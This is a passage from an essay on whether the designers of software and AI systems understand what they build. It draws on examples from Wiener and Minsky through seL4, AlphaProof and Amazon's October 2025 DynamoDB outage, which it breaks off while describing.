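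*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a choice that Hardwig's work presents about knowledge a research group produces together. Either only the group has the knowledge, or each member has it, with trust in colleagues replacing part of the justification. Even if trust can replace some of the justification, it can hardly replace an understanding of how the lift's brake works. So if no member understands the whole lift, either the team does or nobody does.

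*Group Understanding* argues that understanding can belong to a team, drawing on an incident Hutchins described in 1995. After a serious malfunction, the crew of the USS Palau brought the ship safely to anchor, although nobody on the bridge could have done it alone. The paper calls it a deflationary view to say that a group understands something if all or most of its members do. On that view, a team of specialists would understand almost nothing about its own product, because only a minority of its members understand any given part.

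On an inflationary view, a group's understanding doesn't depend solely on whether its members understand. This fits the ship's crew better, but understanding why something is so requires grasping how the reasons bear on it, and it is hard to see what grasping could be if no individual does it. The paper's answer is that a group's grasp consists in its members' depending on one another in a certain way. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, thinks we don't need a group mind, because when people say that a group solved a problem, they mean only that several people brought about the solution together.

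Suppose the lift's door engineer knows that the door sensor can take 300 milliseconds to report an obstruction, and the motor engineer knows that the motor starts 200 milliseconds after the doors meet. Anyone with both figures could work out that the lift may start moving with a passenger's scarf caught in the doors. If the engineers never compare figures, their team, like Kelp's listener with the four languages, has every piece of the explanation but doesn't understand the danger. Engineers who regularly compare figures will find the danger, and it seems fair to say that their team understands how the doors and motor work together, even if Ludwig is right that this is only a way of talking about its members.

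In this example, both engineers would soon understand the problem themselves. The inflationary view matters more when the reasoning is too long for one person, so that each member can state the conclusion but follow only part of the argument for it. In either case, it isn't enough for a team to have all the relevant knowledge. When we ask whether a system is opaque to its designers even after they pool what they know, pooling has to include connecting that knowledge, not just collecting it.

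### Testing with what-if questions

In *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, De Jong and De Haro (2025) build on their earlier criteria for technological understanding by proposing a way to assess how much of it a person has. They suggest asking the person what-if questions, an idea they adapt from a similar test of scientific understanding. The relevant questions depend on the person's role. The examples below apply their scheme to the lift.

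| Role | What the questions concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer** | How a change in structure would affect performance | What if we fitted a lighter counterweight? |
| **Operator** | How a change in circumstances would affect performance, and what to do about it | What if the power failed while the lift was full? |
| **Innovator**, who looks for new uses | Whether the artefact suits a certain aim | What if a hospital wanted to move patients in beds? |

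On this account, people understand an artefact better the more such questions they can answer correctly and the more complex those questions are. De Jong and De Haro use "complex" to mean specific, so asking how much further a faster lift travels before stopping is more complex than asking whether it travels further. How many answers are enough depends on the context. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it for a living without knowing what to do when it breaks down.

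De Jong and De Haro also make the stronger claim that technological understanding "consists in" correct what-if inferences. This seems to fit poorly with one of their own footnotes, where they write that knowing petrol will destroy a diesel engine isn't enough, and that one must also see why. A driver who has only memorised the warning would still answer correctly when asked what petrol would do. An examiner can partly avoid this problem by asking about changes that nobody has tried or written about. But it seems safer to treat correct answers as good evidence of understanding than to equate understanding with the ability to give them.

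### Two engineers with the same score

Two hypothetical engineers, Nora and Tomas, each answer 20 what-if questions about the lift controller, four on each of five topics. One topic is timing faults, where a part does the right thing at the wrong moment, such as a door sensor sending its signal too late. Nora misses all four questions on timing faults, and Tomas misses one on each of the other four topics.

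| Topic | Nora | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next floor | 4 | 3 |
| Doors | 4 | 3 |
| Load and speed | 4 | 3 |
| Power failures | 4 | 3 |
| Timing faults | 0 | 4 |
| **Total out of 20** | **16** | **16** |

Both engineers score 80%, but they would not be equally useful in the same building. Suppose, for simplicity, that these results are a good guide to how each engineer would do on new problems, though four questions per topic is a small sample. In a building where timing faults never occur, Nora would be right every time and Tomas 75% of the time. In one where an unreliable radio link makes half of all problems timing faults, their chances of being right about the next problem would be:

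Nora: ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 50%

Tomas: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.75 = 87.5%

Khalifa notes that some comparisons are messy because one person understands better in one respect and worse in another. The context may then determine who understands better, as the choice of building does here.

The pattern of mistakes also suggests what each engineer lacks. Nora's four mistakes probably have a common cause. She may picture the controller as doing one thing at a time, and if so, a single lesson might correct all four. Tomas's mistakes may have four separate causes, or he may just have been careless. Nora's gap is also easier to work around, because once she knows about it, she can tell which problems to pass on, while Tomas doesn't know which of his answers to distrust.

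Together they could answer all 20 questions, since at least one of them knows each answer. But they disagree about eight questions, and to get those right they must know whom to believe. They will score 20 if they follow Tomas on timing and Nora on everything else, but 16 if Nora always gets her way because she is senior.

The result also depends on who writes the questions. An examiner who had never thought about timing would have left out those four questions and given Nora full marks. This is a serious limitation when designers test themselves, because they can't ask about conditions that haven't occurred to them. De Jong and De Haro don't propose a numerical scale, and they accept that the right questions vary with context, so the example doesn't refute their account. But it suggests that an examiner should record which questions a person missed as well as how many.

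### A false theory that works

An engineer who partly understands a system doesn't know some things about it, whereas one with a false theory is wrong about them. Suppose an engineer believes the lift's motor waits for a signal that the doors have closed. In fact, it waits two seconds, which has always been long enough. The engineer correctly predicts what the lift will do on every trip, perhaps for years. Then the building's owner fits heavier doors that take three seconds to close. An engineer who merely didn't know what the motor was waiting for would have had a reason to check before the doors were fitted, but this engineer sees no need to.

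Philosophers disagree about how much a theory's falsehood reduces understanding when the theory works. Baumberger describes a dispute about sixteenth-century astronomers, when Ptolemy's earth-centred theory was easier to use than Copernicus's and predicted more. If only usefulness counted, a follower of Ptolemy would have understood the planets better than a follower of Copernicus. Wilkenfeld finds this conclusion absurd, while de Regt and Gijsbers accept it. Baumberger suggests imagining that the two theories were equally usable and predicted equally well. The Copernican would then clearly understand the planets better, and the only difference would be that the Copernican theory is closer to the truth.

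Truth matters to understanding, but a mistake about one thing needn't destroy a person's understanding of others. Triewald, for example, partly understood the Newcomen engine even though his theory of steam was false.

### Deliberate simplification

Engineers and scientists also use assumptions they know are false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", and argues that they can help us understand by making important features easier to see. She also insists, as quoted by Hubert and Malfatti, that "much actual science" already gives us an understanding of nature. If she is right, understanding can't require a theory that is true in every detail, because science is full of simplifications.

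Clouds form on too small a scale for most climate models to calculate, so scientists use a simplified formula for their overall effect. Baumberger thinks the scientists still understand climate change reasonably well, but that, other things being equal, they would understand it better if their models represented such processes in more detail.

A simplification differs from a false theory mainly because the person using it knows that it is false and roughly where it will fail. A lift designer might assume that the steel ropes don't stretch, which does no harm in a six-floor building. A designer who would drop the assumption for a sixty-floor tower has simplified the problem, while one who would keep it has a false belief about ropes that hasn't yet caused any trouble.

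### Overconfidence

People can also understand less than they think they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood 48 things, mostly devices, from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices, such as a zip, a cylinder lock or a flush toilet, and rated their understanding again. They rated it a third time after answering a diagnostic question, such as how to pick the lock. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated both how well they had understood the device beforehand and how well they understood it now.

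The students rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them, and higher again after reading the expert's account. Later studies found that people were much less overconfident about facts (such as the names of capital cities), procedures and the plots of films. Overconfidence was greatest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they could work out with the device in front of them for something they already know.

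The students hadn't designed any zips or toilets, so the studies don't measure how overconfident designers are. Designers might be less overconfident, because they have often had to explain their work to colleagues. But a programmer can see every line of a program, and if visible parts encourage overconfidence, programmers could be more overconfident. A designer's feeling of understanding is poor evidence until he or she has tried to explain the system. Designers who admit they don't know how a part works may understand it just as well as those who wrongly think they have nothing left to learn, but they are less likely to make a dangerous change.

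### Trust in a reliable process

Someone can be right to rely on a system without understanding it. Durán and Formanek call their defence of such reliance *computational reliabilism*. In Koskinen's summary, the grounds for thinking an opaque simulation reliable include:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match the world
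- robustness analysis, which shows whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the knowledge of experts in the field.

None of these requires anyone to follow the computation itself. Suppose that a lift has made a million trips without a fault. If its true fault rate were 3 in a million and the trips were independent, the chance of such a record would be

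(1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.05

The owner can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that, at least under the same conditions. But the record doesn't explain why the lift works or help the owner predict what slower doors would do. The same objection applies to computational reliabilism as an account of understanding. A process's reliability is a reason to believe its results, but it doesn't explain how the process arrives at them.

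Durán could reply that the theory was only ever about justification. In *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, he argues that looking inside a program is a poor way to justify its results. If people use a second program to explain the first, they need a reason to trust the second, and perhaps a third program to provide it. Evidence from inside the program also can't easily settle whether the result is right. In one example, a method that highlights the parts of a picture a network relied on seems to support both "flute" and "husky" as the answer. Durán concludes that the evidence has to come from outside the program. Even if he is right, looking inside is still useful to designers, who may want to know what would happen if they changed something.

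Koskinen objects to computational reliabilism for a different reason. Scientists have long used instruments they don't understand, and this was acceptable because somebody else understood the instruments and could take responsibility for them. If an AI system is essentially opaque, scientists who use it are relying on something that no accountable person fully understands, however well it performs.

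Testing can show that a system is reliable without showing how it works. If someone asks why we should believe the system's results, Hardwig's chain of appeals can end with the people who tested it, because they have the evidence that it is reliable. But nobody can end the chain for a question about how the system produces those results if none of its designers has worked that out.

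## Does knowing every part amount to understanding the whole?

Programmers don't need to investigate the insides of an ordinary program, because they wrote it. If they can read every instruction, and the computer only follows those instructions, it is hard to see what else there could be to understand.

### The argument from parts to whole

The thought behind this can be written as an argument:

1. The designers of a system know every instruction or equation in it.
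2. These instructions or equations, together with the inputs, fix everything the system does.
3. So the designers understand what the system does.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers-playing program at IBM, defended something close to this in 1960. He said that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless the machine malfunctions (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He held that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules. *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune*, similarly describes a computer's conclusions as the logical consequences of its data and program.

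A careful defender would concede that a program's output may surprise its designers. But the defender can say that the designers are always able to explain the output, because they can record any run of the program and trace its output back, step by step, to lines they wrote. The defender should also take "the designers" in premise 1 to mean all of them together.

Premise 2 is true of a computer in working order, if we count any random numbers it uses as inputs. Premise 1 is true of many programs and, in a sense, even of neural networks, since their developers have a copy of every weight. So if the argument is sound, no computer system that works properly is opaque to designers who have kept its files.

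### Wiener and Samuel

Samuel was replying to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine unless people put it in. *Science* published the article in May and Samuel's reply in September.

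One of Wiener's main examples was a machine that plays checkers. The simplest kind gives each possible move a score, such as

score = w₁ × (lead in pieces) + w₂ × (freedom to move) + …

and makes the move with the highest score. Its programmer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. A learning machine also goes back over the record of past games, calculates which weights would have suited the games it won, and uses those from then on. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines were markedly better than the people who had programmed them.

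Wiener allowed that people might in principle be able to comprehend every element of any machine's behaviour "sooner or later". But that could be long after the machine has finished its task, or even generations later. He concluded that this kind of programming takes away the designer's "effective understanding" of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. For example, the owner of a bottle factory that runs automatically at maximum output might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

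Samuel answered that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion, but Wiener's argument requires neither belief. Samuel was explaining where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener was asking how much of it a designer can understand in time for the knowledge to be useful. They could both be right about the checkers program. Samuel wrote the procedure that set the weights and could print them out at any time. But to predict the program's move in a difficult position, he would have had to do much of its calculation himself.

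In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". But even a harmless machine can be hard for its designer to understand.

### Minsky on vague ideas in exact languages

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967) that the slogan that a computer does only what it is told is "perfectly true in one sense" and "absolutely false in another". A reviewer had described some programs that Minsky admired as made up of routines for looking things up, searching and comparing. Minsky replied that one might as well say that houses are nothing but arrangements of construction materials.

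He argued against the belief that people can't program a computer to do something unless they know exactly what they want done and how. He thought this belief confuses form with content. A program with a misspelled command won't run, but perfect spelling doesn't show that the programmer has thought the idea through.

Minsky's main example is a question-answering program that Bertram Raphael wrote in 1964. If you type "Dick has a chain", the program must determine whether the chain belongs to Dick or is part of him. A sub-program does this by checking whether earlier sentences mentioned chains as possessions or as parts of things, so the result depends on the order of the conversation. If you had already typed that a chain is part of a bicycle, but not yet that John owns a chain, the program would treat Dick's chain as part of Dick.

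Minsky compares such a sub-program to a court that hears evidence and gives a ruling. In a large program, many of these sub-programs can call one another. The programmer may have written every rule they follow and still have only a "sketchy idea" of when a given one will be called.

He also predicted that several people would soon add to the same program independently, so that "no one of the programmers will understand it all". Those programmers could share what they know, but they would still have to work out how their parts interact, just as the engineers of the lift's doors and motor would.

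### From "fixed" to "understood"

Another of Minsky's examples is short enough to check by hand. It is a method for finding the square root of a number X, which he attributes to Isaac Newton:

1. Start with the guess R = 1.
2. Replace R with the average of R and X/R.
3. If R² differs from X by more than 0.001, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

For X = 2, the guesses are 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142, and the program stops. Every step is school arithmetic. Even so, Minsky says that until someone has analyzed the program mathematically, we should regard it as expressing a useful but poorly understood idea.

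The central idea of the analysis is that if the guess R is too big, then X/R is too small, so the true root lies between them and their average is a better guess. This isn't written in any of the three steps, but a designer who has realised it can predict that the method would also work from a starting guess of 10.

The designer could still miss that the program gets the square root of 0.0001 wrong. The root is 0.01, but the program stops at about 0.032, more than three times too large, because 0.032² is already within 0.001 of 0.0001. This fault follows from three steps that anyone could memorize, yet people could use the program for years without noticing it. Minsky's own listing contains another mistake, at least in the revised text of the essay. Its last instruction prints the remaining error instead of the root.

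So a person can know all the instructions that determine a system's behaviour without understanding that behaviour. Nobody is *logically omniscient*, which is the philosophical term for knowing everything that follows from what one knows. The argument also needs the premise that the designers have worked out the consequences that matter to them. They may have done so for a particular system, but writing it doesn't guarantee that they have.

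The consequences of simple rules can be extremely difficult to work out. The Collatz procedure starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps from 26, but 111 steps from 27, with the number climbing as high as 9,232 along the way. Mathematicians knew both rules, but for decades they were unable to prove that the procedure reaches 1 from every starting number.

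The defender's best point was that designers can trace any run. They can trace all 111 steps from 27, but the trace doesn't explain why 27 takes so much longer than 26, or show that 28 takes only 18 steps. To find out how long 28 takes, they would have to run the procedure again. But De Jong and De Haro count an artefact as intelligible to people only if those people can recognise some consequences of operating it without operating it. The difference matters for a device like a pacemaker, because its designers need to know what it will do before it goes into a patient.

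### How many paths a program has

Designers who can't work out a program's behaviour from its text can try testing it. But each independent yes-or-no choice in the program doubles the number of possible paths.

| Independent choices | Paths | Time to test them all, at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a second |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | About 12 days |
| 60 | About 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | More than 36 million years |

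Symons and Horner estimate that typical software has one such choice for every ten lines. A very short program of 1,000 lines would then have 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. They calculate that testing one path per second would take about ten trillion lifetimes of the universe. They estimate that the largest program anyone could test completely within five to ten years has about 300 lines. They reach this figure by taking 2³⁰ as roughly 10⁸ when it is about 10⁹, but correcting the error only lowers the limit to about 280 lines.

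Loops make the number of paths harder to define, because a program can repeat a loop any number of times. In *Automatically Computing Path Complexity of Programs*, Bang, Aydin and Bultan therefore count only the paths up to a chosen length and calculate how fast the number grows as that length increases.

Symons and Horner argue that engineers can't assume that testing a sample of a program's paths works like polling a sample of people. Standard statistics applies only if the errors behave like random variables, they say, and there is no guarantee of this in software with many branches. A thermometer that is right at 20 and 22 degrees is probably right at 21, but a program that works on two paths may fail on a third that has little in common with them. This seems too pessimistic about sampling in general. If engineers draw their tests from the same mix of cases as ordinary use, they can estimate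 how often the program will fail, although they can't tell from the estimate which untested path contains the fault.

Symons and Horner also consider having a second program run the tests. They object that engineers would then have to test the second program too, and that nobody has a general way to generate such programs automatically.

Their figures show that engineers can't test every path of a typical program, but they sometimes conclude more than this. They mention that nobody needs to test how a car's airbag software behaves above 300 miles per hour, and add that "we know nothing" about its behaviour in such untested cases. But an engineer can read the code. Suppose that a car dealer's program adds the prices of whichever of 30 optional extras a customer ticks:

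total = basic price + sum of the prices of the ticked extras

If the program handles each tick with a separate yes-or-no choice, it has over a billion paths, yet anyone who can add understands all of them. The Collatz procedure has hardly any choices but is far harder to understand. The number of paths is therefore a good measure of how hard a program is to test exhaustively, but a poor measure of how hard it is to understand.

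### What Rice's theorem rules out

Designers might also hope for a program that reads other programs and reports how they will behave. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem that limits what such a program could do. The theorem covers any property of a program that

- concerns which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and not, for example, how many lines it has
- belongs to some programs but not to all.

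Rice proved that, for any such property, no single method can take every possible program and always answer correctly whether it has the property.

Suppose someone offers you a checker that can tell, for any program, whether it doubles every number you give it. Take any program P that needs no input, and write a new program Q:

1. Run P.
2. When P has finished, return twice the input.

If P eventually stops, Q doubles every number. If P runs forever, Q never reaches step 2 and returns nothing. The checker's result for Q would therefore show whether P stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops, so the checker can't exist. The course notes *Any interesting, general program analysis is undecidable* state the general result in their title.

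The theorem doesn't imply that there is any particular program people can't understand. If P just prints "hello", you can see at once that Q doubles its input. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that works for most of the programs engineers write and returns "don't know" for the rest. The theorem does assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but this makes little difference in practice.

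People often overlook these limits. In *Fetzer*, a mailing-list discussion, the engineer Crocker (2019) recalls hearing several times that Turing's result shows that nobody can prove software correct. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) offer their own proof that no method can check every program against its specification, a statement of what the program should do. They acknowledge that probably no practising scientist in the field was hoping for such a method.

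*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains what Turing's result implies for individual programs. Suppose you could prove from a set of axioms, for every program, either that it stops or that it doesn't. You could then list all the proofs until you reached the one about your program. That would be a general method for deciding whether programs stop, which Turing showed to be impossible. So for any fixed set of axioms that proves only truths, there are programs that never stop but can't be proved from those axioms never to stop. An engineer could in principle write one, but someone designing a lift controller has no reason to, and can usually choose a program that is easier to reason about.

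### Dijkstra and manageable programs

In *The Humble Programmer*, a 1972 lecture, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra recommended that programmers confine themselves to "intellectually manageable programs". He argued that, with the right structure, the effort of understanding a program needn't grow faster than its length. Others had suggested that the effort must grow with the square of the length, but Dijkstra replied that nobody had proved this.

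In his notes on composing large programs, Dijkstra considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-digit binary numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years on computers of the time. He concluded that people can't establish that such a device is correct while treating it as a black box and have to use what they know about its structure. This is also a good answer to the path counts, since an engineer who understands long multiplication doesn't need to try all the pairs.

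He also worked out how reliable the parts of a large program must be. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that all of them are correct is

P = pᴺ

If a system has 100 parts and each is 99% likely to be correct, the probability that all of them are correct is about 37%. So a designer who is fairly sure of every part should not be at all sure of the whole, even before considering how the parts interact.

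Dijkstra's advice supplies the premise missing from the argument from parts to whole. Designers who choose a structure that lets them work out the behaviour they care about will understand that behaviour. This gives designers a reason to choose such a structure, but it doesn't show that they do. Dijkstra predicted that by the end of the 1970s programmers would be able to build ambitious systems that were virtually free of bugs. More than thirty years later, the blog Wordyard (2006) remarked that this was "still nowhere in sight", and suggested that the demand for new kinds of software always works against keeping programs manageable.

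Programmers don't always want advice on how to understand their programs. In *Programming methodologies, their objectives and their nature*, Dijkstra recalls telling the staff of a large software firm how to prove programs correct. The managers were not interested, because bugs and poor documentation brought in maintenance contracts. The programmers felt he was spoiling the magic of their craft by urging them to keep understanding what they were doing. Designers could have avoided this kind of opacity, but it still limits what they understand.

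### The seL4 kernel

Engineers have since proved things about much larger programs than Newton's. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research centre NICTA, reported a proof that seL4 meets its specification. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It has about 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is closer to what the processor runs. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

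By Symons and Horner's rule of thumb, 8,700 lines of code have about 2⁸⁷⁰ paths, or 10²⁶². Instead of going through them one at a time, the seL4 team wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do and proved that the C code does only what the specification allows. Much of the work went into finding *invariants*, statements that remain true after every operation. One example is that every reference to an object in memory leads to an object of the right type. An invariant covers any number of paths at once, much as the formula for the car dealer's total does.

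The 2009 proof relied on several assumptions:

- The compiler translates the C code correctly.
- The assembly code is correct.
- The code that starts the kernel is correct.
- The hardware works as its manual describes.

Later work extended the proof to the machine code, so the team no longer had to trust the compiler. The assumption that the hardware works correctly is harder to remove. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, quoted in the reading list *Philosophy of Computer Science*, hoped for confidence in programs "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", and that limit remains. A proof also cannot show that the specification is what people want.

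The kernel is good evidence that designers can master a complicated system, but also that knowing every part is not enough to understand the whole. Testing had found 16 faults in the C code, and the attempt to prove the code correct turned up another 144, although the team had written the code and could read it. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years, while the proof took about twenty, including work on tools. Most of the work on the proof would have been unnecessary if knowing every line had been enough.

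### Does a checked proof explain anything?

Someone can have a proof that a system meets its specification without understanding why it does. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs would never play the role that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to one another, simplifying it and using it elsewhere. De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to treat this way, and would be hard to manage because real programs keep changing and have complicated specifications. The seL4 team showed that people can manage them for at least some real software, but people still learn little from a proof that only a machine has read.

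Suppose two engineers work with seL4. One helped find the invariants, while the other received the finished kernel and ran Isabelle, which accepted the proof. The second engineer knows that the kernel meets its specification, and has better grounds for this than any record of successful tests could give. But only the first is likely to be able to say what would happen if a certain line were missing. The second could delete the line and run Isabelle again. The checker would probably stop at a particular step of the proof, and the engineer could begin to learn why the line was there by studying that step. So a checked proof can help people understand a system, but having one isn't the same as understanding it.

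AI systems now write proofs too, so there may be no engineer who found the key steps. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in the language of Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle, and Lean accepted them. One of the problems asks which real numbers α make the sum

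⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even whole numbers, including zero and the negative ones.

Someone who trusts Lean and has never opened the proof knows that 4 qualifies and that 3 and 4.5 don't. But suppose the sum had to be a multiple of n only when n is odd. Lean's verdict on the original problem doesn't settle whether any more numbers would then qualify. A person who has worked through the case of whole numbers can answer, because if α is whole, nothing needs rounding and the sum is

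α × n(n + 1)/2

When n is odd, (n + 1)/2 is a whole number, so the sum is a multiple of n whether α is even or odd. The number 3 would then qualify too.

An engineer who gets both a program and its correctness proof from an AI system is in the same position as the person who trusts Lean, at least until somebody studies the proof.

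## Large software systems and the people who wrote them

In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* "Incomprehensible Programs". He was writing mainly about large programs that teams had built over many years and that governments and companies already depended on. By the time such a system came into use, most of its original programmers had left or moved on to other work, and no person or small team could understand its inner workings. Weizenbaum quoted Minsky's prediction that a programmer whose program grows through patches he only half understands will lose track of the details and begin to hope where he used to know.

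Weizenbaum also supervised a master's thesis on the subject, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980). Rosenberg set out to define "incomprehensible", a word she thought computer scientists and social critics both used too loosely.

### Rosenberg's definition

According to Rosenberg, whether people can comprehend a system depends on the context in which they use it and the criteria by which they judge it, so incomprehensibility is not a fixed property of the system. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who work with it every day and incomprehensible to the analysts who have to modify it, because modifying it is harder than using it.

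Rosenberg uses "system" to mean the people who design, maintain and use the computers as well as the machines and programs. This lets her include a failure that reading the code would not reveal, in which people can't see how the system relates to the problem they think it solves. When Bank of America computerised its operations in the late 1960s, the designers discovered that no organised set of rules governed banking. Staff had dealt with unusual cases informally, one at a time. The designers had to write the rules themselves, which unintentionally made the bank's decisions less personal.

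Rosenberg didn't think that size alone made a system incomprehensible. Her main counterexample was MACSYMA, a very large program for solving problems in calculus. Because mathematicians agree on the theory behind it, a user can recognise a mistake. If the program gave x³ as the integral of x², the user could differentiate x³, get 3x², and see that the answer was three times too big. But the user couldn't tell from calculus which line of the program lost the factor of ⅓. Rosenberg granted that repairing a system takes a different kind of knowledge from understanding the theory of what it does, so MACSYMA could baffle the people who maintain it even if its users find it comprehensible.

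Rosenberg's central claim is that incomprehensible systems force people to trust them. Someone who can't follow a computer's work and doesn't have time to redo it by hand must either accept the output or stop using the computer. She calls much of this trust unjustified, but a long record of correct results can justify relying on a process nobody has followed. She is more persuasive about responsibility. If so many people have worked on a system that nobody can be called its author, then nobody can explain a bad decision or promise that a change will be safe, even if the system has a good record.

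### Patches, departures and unplanned interactions

The thesis also explains how people can write every line of a program and end up not understanding it. When programmers find a fault in a system already in use, they patch it, because restructuring the program would be expensive and, after the interesting work of tracking down the fault, tedious. People also come and go, until the team that maintains the system is no longer the team that made the early decisions. Managers divide the work into narrow tasks, and the programmers who carry them out may have little idea how their part fits into the whole.

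These causes produce two kinds of ignorance. One is the loss of an understanding that somebody once had. Suppose a payroll program gives one extra day's leave to everyone hired before April 1998. The programmer who wrote that line knew it came from a union agreement, but she has since retired. Her successors can see what the line does but not why it is there, and they don't dare delete it.

Now suppose that one programmer writes a routine that moves former employees to an archive at midnight at the end of each month. Another writes a routine that runs at one o'clock every morning and pays a leaving bonus to anyone on the main list whose last day was the day before. People who leave on the last day of a month never get their bonus, and no one has ever known this, including the two programmers.

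The first kind of ignorance can easily be harder to cure than the second. A patient reader could work out what happens to the bonus, because everything needed is in the code. The code doesn't contain the union agreement, so if the company has thrown away its copy and the retired programmer has forgotten, no one can recover the reason by reading the code.

Researchers have tried to estimate a project's *truck factor* (or bus factor), the smallest number of people whose sudden loss would leave it unable to continue. In 2016 Guilherme Avelino and colleagues did this for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They used the record of changes to identify each file's main authors, then removed the most prolific authors one by one until more than half the files had no author left. In 65% of the projects, this took only one or two people.

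Avelino and colleagues also asked developers from 67 projects whether the estimates were right. Developers agreed at least partly with the method's list of main authors in 84% of the valid answers, but with the truck factor itself in only 53%. Some of the others may have thought that colleagues could learn the orphaned files by reading them. The method is based on who wrote a file, which is only a rough guide to who understands it now.

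Evidence about ignorance of the second kind comes mostly from failures. In March 2017, engineers and researchers met to compare reviews of breakdowns at their companies, and published the *STELLA Report from the SNAFUcatchers Workshop on Coping With Complexity* (2017). About 20 experts took part, according to *STELLA* (2020), a later summary on a computer-science blog. The report points out that engineers never see a running system directly. They see graphs, logs and the replies to commands they type, and each builds a mental model of the system from these. The models differ between engineers and go out of date as the system changes. During a breakdown, engineers often found that the system did not work as they had believed, and had to correct their models while repairing it.

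The report uses the term *dark debt* for weaknesses that arise from the way parts interact and that nobody recognises until something breaks. Programmers usually know when they have taken a shortcut in the code and can plan to tidy it up later, but they can't plan to remove dark debt because they don't know it exists. Since the participants had come to discuss breakdowns, their cases can't show how often engineers' models are good enough. But the participants were skilled and ran these systems themselves, so the surprises weren't due to incompetence.

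### Contracts between layers

Any modern program relies on software that its programmers didn't write, such as an operating system, a database, and libraries of ready-made functions. They normally know these components only by their interfaces, which specify what each component accepts and what it should do in return. This might seem to mean that no programmer really understands any program.

Sebastian Hans (2026), in *Understanding how software works*, answers this objection as a working software architect. He admits that he doesn't understand his own programs down to the lowest layer. He rarely needs to, because each layer has a specification, or contract, that defines what he can rely on. If a layer breaks its contract, he or someone else can examine it, because the steps that carry his code from one layer to the next are deterministic (the same input always gives the same result). For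 example, if he suspected a fault in the Java compiler, he could study the compiler himself or pay one of its developers to do so.

This is a good defence of relying on a single component. Not knowing how something works does little harm if you could find out whenever you needed to, and somebody already understands the compiler. But the contracts have to cover what matters. The programmer of the leaving bonus could have relied on a contract saying that the list contains all current employees and anyone who left yesterday, which is true on most nights of the year. Hans himself makes an exception for programs that do several things at once. Their results can depend on which activity finishes first, a fault called a race condition that is notoriously difficult to track down. A race condition caused one of the biggest computer failures of 2025.

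### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, its customers in northern Virginia lost access to a database service called DynamoDB, and the trouble spread to many other services. AWS published its own explanation in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

To use DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in DNS, the internet's address book, and gets the addresses of machines that can handle the request. These machines change all the time, so AWS updates the address book automatically. One component, the Planner, keeps producing new plans that list the machines to use. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, run independently in different locations so the work can continue if one fails. An Enactor picks up the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the plan in force,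 then applies it to the service's addresses one after another. Finally, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it has just applied.

On the night of the failure, events happened in this order:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found that it was new enough, and began to apply it. Unusual delays then held it up.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans. A second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
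3. The second Enactor began to delete old plans.
4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its own. Its check had been correct when it was made, but by now was badly out of date.
5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the slow Enactor's plan because it was so old. But that plan was now in force, so the address book had no machines left to list for DynamoDB.
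6. With the active plan missing, no Enactor could apply another one, and people had to repair the address book by hand.

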